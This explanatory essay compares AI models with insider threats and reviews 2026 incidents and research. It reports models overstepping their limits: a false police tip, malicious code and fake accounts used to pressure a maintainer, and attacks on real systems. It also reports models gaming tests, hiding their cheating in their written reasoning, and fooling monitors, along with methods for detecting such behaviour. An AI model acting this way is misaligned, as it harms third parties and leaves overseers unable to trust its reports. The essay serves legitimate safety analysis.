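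Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved homicide and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip. Claude claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

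A person who invented evidence about a killing would seem cruel or disturbed. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip for a more mundane reason: its task was to try out web pages, and this page had a form. A clearer instruction would probably have prevented it. This explanation fits the other cases less well, because an agent that works around a fee or a limit has met a restriction and continued anyway.

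### The UK test in July 2026

The most serious case came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

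In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models tested made 19 attempts to hack third parties and that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet.

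The method resembles the xz Utils attack, in which Jia Tan exploited a maintainer's trust. Jia Tan worked for more than two years toward some purpose outside the project, whereas Mythos 5 was trying to complete an exercise its testers had set. According to The Record, AISI said in August that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", but that the agent's activity showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors".

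In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to test the defence that Mythos 5 thought everyone involved was part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results.

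Anthropic had already revised its explanation of four similar incidents, in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. It first said that the models seemed to have believed their targets were simulated. In September 2026, it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs.

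The company reran parts of the sessions with altered evidence. In the case involving Mythos 5, clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding session were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

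Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise, partly because the company's name matched the fictional target's. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no sign that a model in any of the four incidents was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task or trying to evade oversight. It identified two underlying problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

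Criminal law has long recognised recklessness as a category between mistake and malice. A driver who races through a crowded street may not want to hurt anyone, but courts treat that driver more harshly than one who misreads a sign. "Reckless" describes Mythos 5's behaviour better than "overeager" or "malicious".

### Whether "malicious employee" is the wrong picture

Critics of the comparison can point out that these cases show little sign of disloyalty. If models cause harm by trying too hard, companies should focus on clear instructions, narrow permissions, isolated test systems and confirmation before irreversible steps. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Investigators looking for a disloyal model might overlook the gap in the instructions that caused the problem.

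This is a strong argument about where to spend money first. But clearer instructions help only if understanding the situation changes what the agent does. They would probably have prevented the false police tip, and clues about authorisation did restrain Opus 4.7. Clearer instructions would have done much less to restrain Mythos 5, which kept attacking when the evidence of real harm was stronger. A company needs barriers that can stop an agent that keeps trying, and these are much the same barriers it would build against a malicious one.

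Official definitions of insider risk don't require malice, as defenders of the comparison point out. That justifies calling a model an insider, but not picturing it as a malicious employee, who would plan ahead, hide evidence and wait for a good moment. A company that expects those habits may watch for the wrong signs, since a reckless agent may do its damage openly, during an ordinary task.

Their second reply is that how often models misbehave today does not limit what later models will do. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by that summer. It put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The 2026 incidents caused no catastrophe, so they don't contradict that judgement, but Anthropic admits that its tests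 before release did not show that Mythos 5 had problems this severe.

A model can also misbehave less often and still be more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, whose skill lets them take climbers to more dangerous places. If misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer while each case does 100 times as much damage, expected harm rises tenfold.

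The third reply is that monitoring would miss a motive that a model hides well. Suppose a review of a million tasks found no malicious act at all, which is a cleaner result than DeepMind reported. If malicious acts occur independently at a rate p, and the monitor catches a share c of them, then

chance of finding none in n tasks ≈ e^(−n × p × c)

This chance falls below 5% when n × p × c is greater than about 3. A clean review is therefore good evidence only that p is below 3 / (n × c).

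| Share of malicious acts the monitor would catch | Highest rate consistent with a clean review of a million tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million tasks |
| 10% | 30 per million |
| 1% | 300 per million |
| None | No limit |

Shah and Flynn say DeepMind tracks the share of misaligned behaviour that monitoring catches, but their announcement gives no figure. The share may be lower for a clever model than for a clumsy one. When Anthropic tested one kind of monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because the model's written reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so it can't rule out that a model will misbehave when it gets an unusual opportunity.

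The argument from hidden motives cannot treat a clean record as evidence of concealment, because a model with no motive would have the same record as one that concealed its motive perfectly. Defenders of the comparison need direct evidence that models hide what they are doing, and there is some. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which an experimental model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools without being trained to do either. Graves reports that Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity suggested it was considering how to avoid detection.

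These cases show that training can produce concealment. The first involved an experimental model that Anthropic was using to study this, and in the second, the model hid its cheating on a task. Neither shows that a model in ordinary use has a lasting aim of its own. On present evidence, companies should expect reckless agents now and treat malicious ones as a possibility that their monitoring can't yet rule out.

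### Evidence that would separate the two

An agent that often misreads its instructions should err in both directions, sometimes requesting too much access and sometimes too little, or deleting useful logs in some cases and keeping unneeded ones in others. Investigators could therefore sort flagged events by their effect on oversight. If an agent's apparent mistakes usually gave it more access or made it harder to monitor, even when neither helped with the task, misreading would be a poor explanation.

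Researchers can also correct an agent's supposed mistake and see whether the behaviour stops, as Anthropic did when it reran the sessions with altered evidence. If it stops, the agent had probably misunderstood. If it continues, the agent may be reckless or may have an aim of its own, and this test does not distinguish between the two.

To distinguish recklessness from a hidden aim, researchers can change what the model stands to gain or lose while keeping the task the same. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested models for sabotage in scenarios that varied factors such as whether the model faced replacement and how much autonomy it had. A reckless agent should cause about as much damage whether or not it faces replacement, because the threat doesn't help it finish the task. If sabotage rose sharply with the threat, especially when the sabotage made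 the assigned work worse, the model would look much more like an employee with a motive.

A fall in misbehaviour is hard to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Newer models also behaved better when AISI's incident was recreated, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have made the models less reckless, or they may have recognised that they were being tested.

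## Testing and observing a model compared with a person

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Employers have the same problem with people, who know when they are in a job interview. But a model is much easier to examine in other ways. An employee has a private life, legal rights and a mind that nobody can look into. A company can test a model at length before trusting it, run it again from the same starting point, record everything it does and partly examine its internal activity. Someone who pictures a model as a malicious employee may overlook these advantages and become too pessimistic.

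### Tempting staff and tempting models

In *Control & Computer Security*, Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, talks with Shlegeris about how the US government guards against insiders. About four million people hold US security clearances. Investigators may look into an applicant's life back to the age of 18 and knock on neighbours' doors. Agencies still assume that some untrustworthy people get through, and small teams look for signs of them.

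Agencies rarely offer randomly chosen employees a chance to sell secrets. Kelly explained that sting operations are expensive and risk entrapment, or inducing someone to commit a crime they were not otherwise inclined to commit. Investigators therefore need reasonable suspicion first. Kelly also said that employees have constitutional rights and AI models don't. The US Constitution mainly restrains the government, so a private company has more freedom to run such tests, but its staff would probably resent them just as much.

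Employers run milder tests. The agency that screens US airline passengers sometimes sends banned items past its own staff to see if they notice, and many organisations send their employees fake phishing emails. Kelly once fell for one and had never heard of anyone being fired for that. These tests measure alertness, not loyalty, and someone planning to sell secrets may be very good at spotting a fake email.

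A company can spend more time testing a model's loyalty than a person's because it gets so much more work out of the same system. Shlegeris compared a model to "an employee who lives for a million years", whose employer could spend 1,000 years, or 0.1% of that working life, on staged temptations. The same share of a 40-year career is about two weeks, which may not be long enough to stage one convincing approach by a supposed foreign spy. The results also apply, at least roughly, to every copy of the model.

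Because a company can erase a model's memory of a test, it can run the same test many times, which exposes rare misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has a 99% chance of passing a single test but only about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. The company can also rerun a situation with one detail changed, which an employer cannot do with an employee. Anthropic did this with the sessions in which its models attacked real systems.

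In an earlier talk, Shlegeris pointed out that a company can review everything its models take in and put out, whereas it can't observe employees after they go home. Interpreting these records is harder than collecting them. Kelly said that most minor security violations in government come from people trying to get their jobs done, and Shlegeris replied that this must make malicious acts harder to identify. Agents that regularly work around restrictions to finish a task make malicious acts harder to identify for the same reason.

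### A duty to look inside

An intelligence agency can watch its officers, check their finances and interview them, but it can't inspect their thoughts. With a model, it can study the training data, probe the weights and partly translate the internal activity. Graves argues that an institution that could inspect a trusted subject in this way and chose not to would struggle to defend that choice later. The government's duty of care grows as methods of inspection improve.

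Graves also recommends that agencies re-examine their models periodically, as they do officers with clearances, because a model that was safe when the agency acquired it may not stay safe. They should record which reports each model helped shape. If a model later proved unreliable, its developer could correct it, but only the agency could work out which intelligence judgements to reopen.

The argument is persuasive for an organisation that has access to the model's weights, but one that rents a model has to rely on the developer to inspect it. The duty is also only as useful as what the inspection reveals, and an agency could comply by using a method that is often wrong.

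### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate these into English. One copy of Claude learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the description scores.

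The method suggests that Claude recognises tests more often than it admits. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the descriptions showed signs of recognition 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. It was below 1% in real conversations that users had let Anthropic train on. In a version of the blackmail experiment, Claude sometimes chose not to blackmail the engineer. It wrote nothing about a test, but the description of its activity included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

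Anthropic also tested whether the method could uncover a hidden motive. Its researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. When investigators couldn't see the training data responsible, those who could read the descriptions identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those using other tools. Even with the descriptions, most attempts failed, and a scheming model would try not to leave such obvious clues.

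The descriptions can be wrong. Some include phrases that don't appear in the text the model was reading, which a researcher can easily check. An invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much computation to run on every part of a long session, so for now a company can use it only to examine selected moments.

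### Behaving for the examiner

Recognising a test matters mainly if it changes a model's behaviour. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research could not rule out that such recognition partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025) gave more direct evidence in a talk the following month, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. He reported that a model did more covert harm when researchers removed its awareness of being tested, and less when they added such awareness. The effect was clear but partial. Hobbhahn suggested this may be because models weigh several goals at once, or because deleting the visible signs of awareness leaves some of it in place.

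Models now recognize more often that they are being tested. Hobbhahn gave recognition rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Anthropic examined its newer models' internal activity during automated audits and found that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to recognise a test and let that influence a choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. The 43% therefore doesn't show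 whether Mythos 5.2 would behave worse in real use.

Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), tried to measure the effect in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. On one task that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a task that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could understate its cheating almost fivefold.

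Other evidence is more reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately recognised about 29% of its audits as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of recognition, the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. Even then, it behaved better than two older models did without suppression. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain only some of the model's good behaviour.

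A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test, whereas few employees would mistake their real work for a test. Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it reasoned that they were simulated.

### Google's training error

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it to find out what a model is trying to do. Employers have no such record of an employee's thoughts. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching cheating than watching actions and results alone. A weaker model can do the reading. However, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led to its answer.

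Training can make the reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came from it.

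| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the model's reasoning, its mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

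Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the training was working, even though shortcuts had probably become more common. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features that suggest them, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

People respond to similar pressure. If a company punishes staff who admit in emails that they skipped a safety check, some will start doing the check, and others will keep skipping it but stop mentioning that in their emails. The company then learns less from the emails about what its staff are doing.

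Written reasoning remains useful, since the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. But a stated plan to cheat is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If a monitor finds no such plan, the model may be honest or may have stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other companies may be tempted to penalise it, because *CoT Monitoring* found that a small amount of such training can make agents both more capable and better aligned. A company can also do this by accident, as Google did, and its customers could not easily tell.

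Training may have this effect even when nobody penalises the reasoning. OpenAI found that one of its models reasoned more about feedback and oversight as training went on, and warned that such reasoning may not stay visible in what a model writes. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any other current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for measuring this did not yet exist.

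### What the polygraph missed

Vetting people also relies on responses that they can control. Polygraph tests failed to expose Aldrich Ames, a spy inside the CIA. Investigators eventually caught him through his finances, reports from sources and an inquiry by several agencies. Graves concludes that monitoring is less reliable the better its subject can perform for it, and warns that a model can come to perform in its visible reasoning too.

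Everyone who takes a polygraph test knows it is a test, so a model that recognises fewer than half of its tests is, in that respect, easier to examine than Ames was. But employers also use evidence from outside interviews and polygraphs. A background check covers years when the applicant had no particular reason to impress an investigator, and Ames's spending revealed more about him than his answers did.

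For a model, the closest equivalent to a background investigation is a review of its ordinary work. Anthropic's readings showed signs of test recognition in under 1% of real conversations, so a model probably isn't changing its behaviour for a test in most of them. The company can keep a full record of this work, while an investigator who interviews neighbours learns only what they remember. But ordinary work seldom includes a serious temptation, so a model may have a clean record because it never had an opportunity worth taking. Many bank insiders also had clean records when their employers hired them.

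### Which advantages survive

The ability to run a huge number of tests is the advantage that shrinks most if a model can recognise tests. If a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about real use. The table shows how much an employer could conclude, with 95% confidence, if the model passed all 1,000 tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative tests | Highest rate of misbehaviour consistent with a perfect score |
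|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

At the rate Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2, the employer would lose little and could make up the loss by running more tests. Once a model recognises nearly every test, even 1,000 years of tests would mainly show how it behaves in tests. The problem may become serious sooner than the table suggests, because models probably don't recognise tests at random. An opportunity to do something catastrophic is rare in ordinary work, so it may look suspicious. In that case, the tests a model fails to recognise would mostly involve lesser temptations.

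Rerunning a real session is more robust because a model can distinguish a test from real work only by a difference in its input. If investigators restore a session to the moment before a harmful act, the model receives the same text as it did the first time. This advantage shrinks as the rerun continues, because someone has to simulate what would have happened next, and the model may detect flaws in the simulation. The method also requires a real session to start from.

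Full recording also works when the model knows about it, because knowing that a log exists doesn't let the model erase it. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, its employer gets good behaviour for as long as the watching continues. Shops put cameras over the till for the same reason. The protection fails if the model can work out which logs nobody reads, or can do irreversible harm before anyone reads them.

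Reading a model's internal activity is the best hope for detecting when it is performing for a test, because this method has already shown that models recognised tests without saying so in their written reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that monitoring a model's output will systematically miss such awareness. Even so, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

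Developers could also destroy this advantage. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking internal readings would encourage it to produce them even when it was doing something harmful, much as Google's penalty discouraged its model from mentioning shortcuts. Developers will be tempted to do this whenever a reading looks bad, and a company that rents the model would have to trust them when they said they had not.
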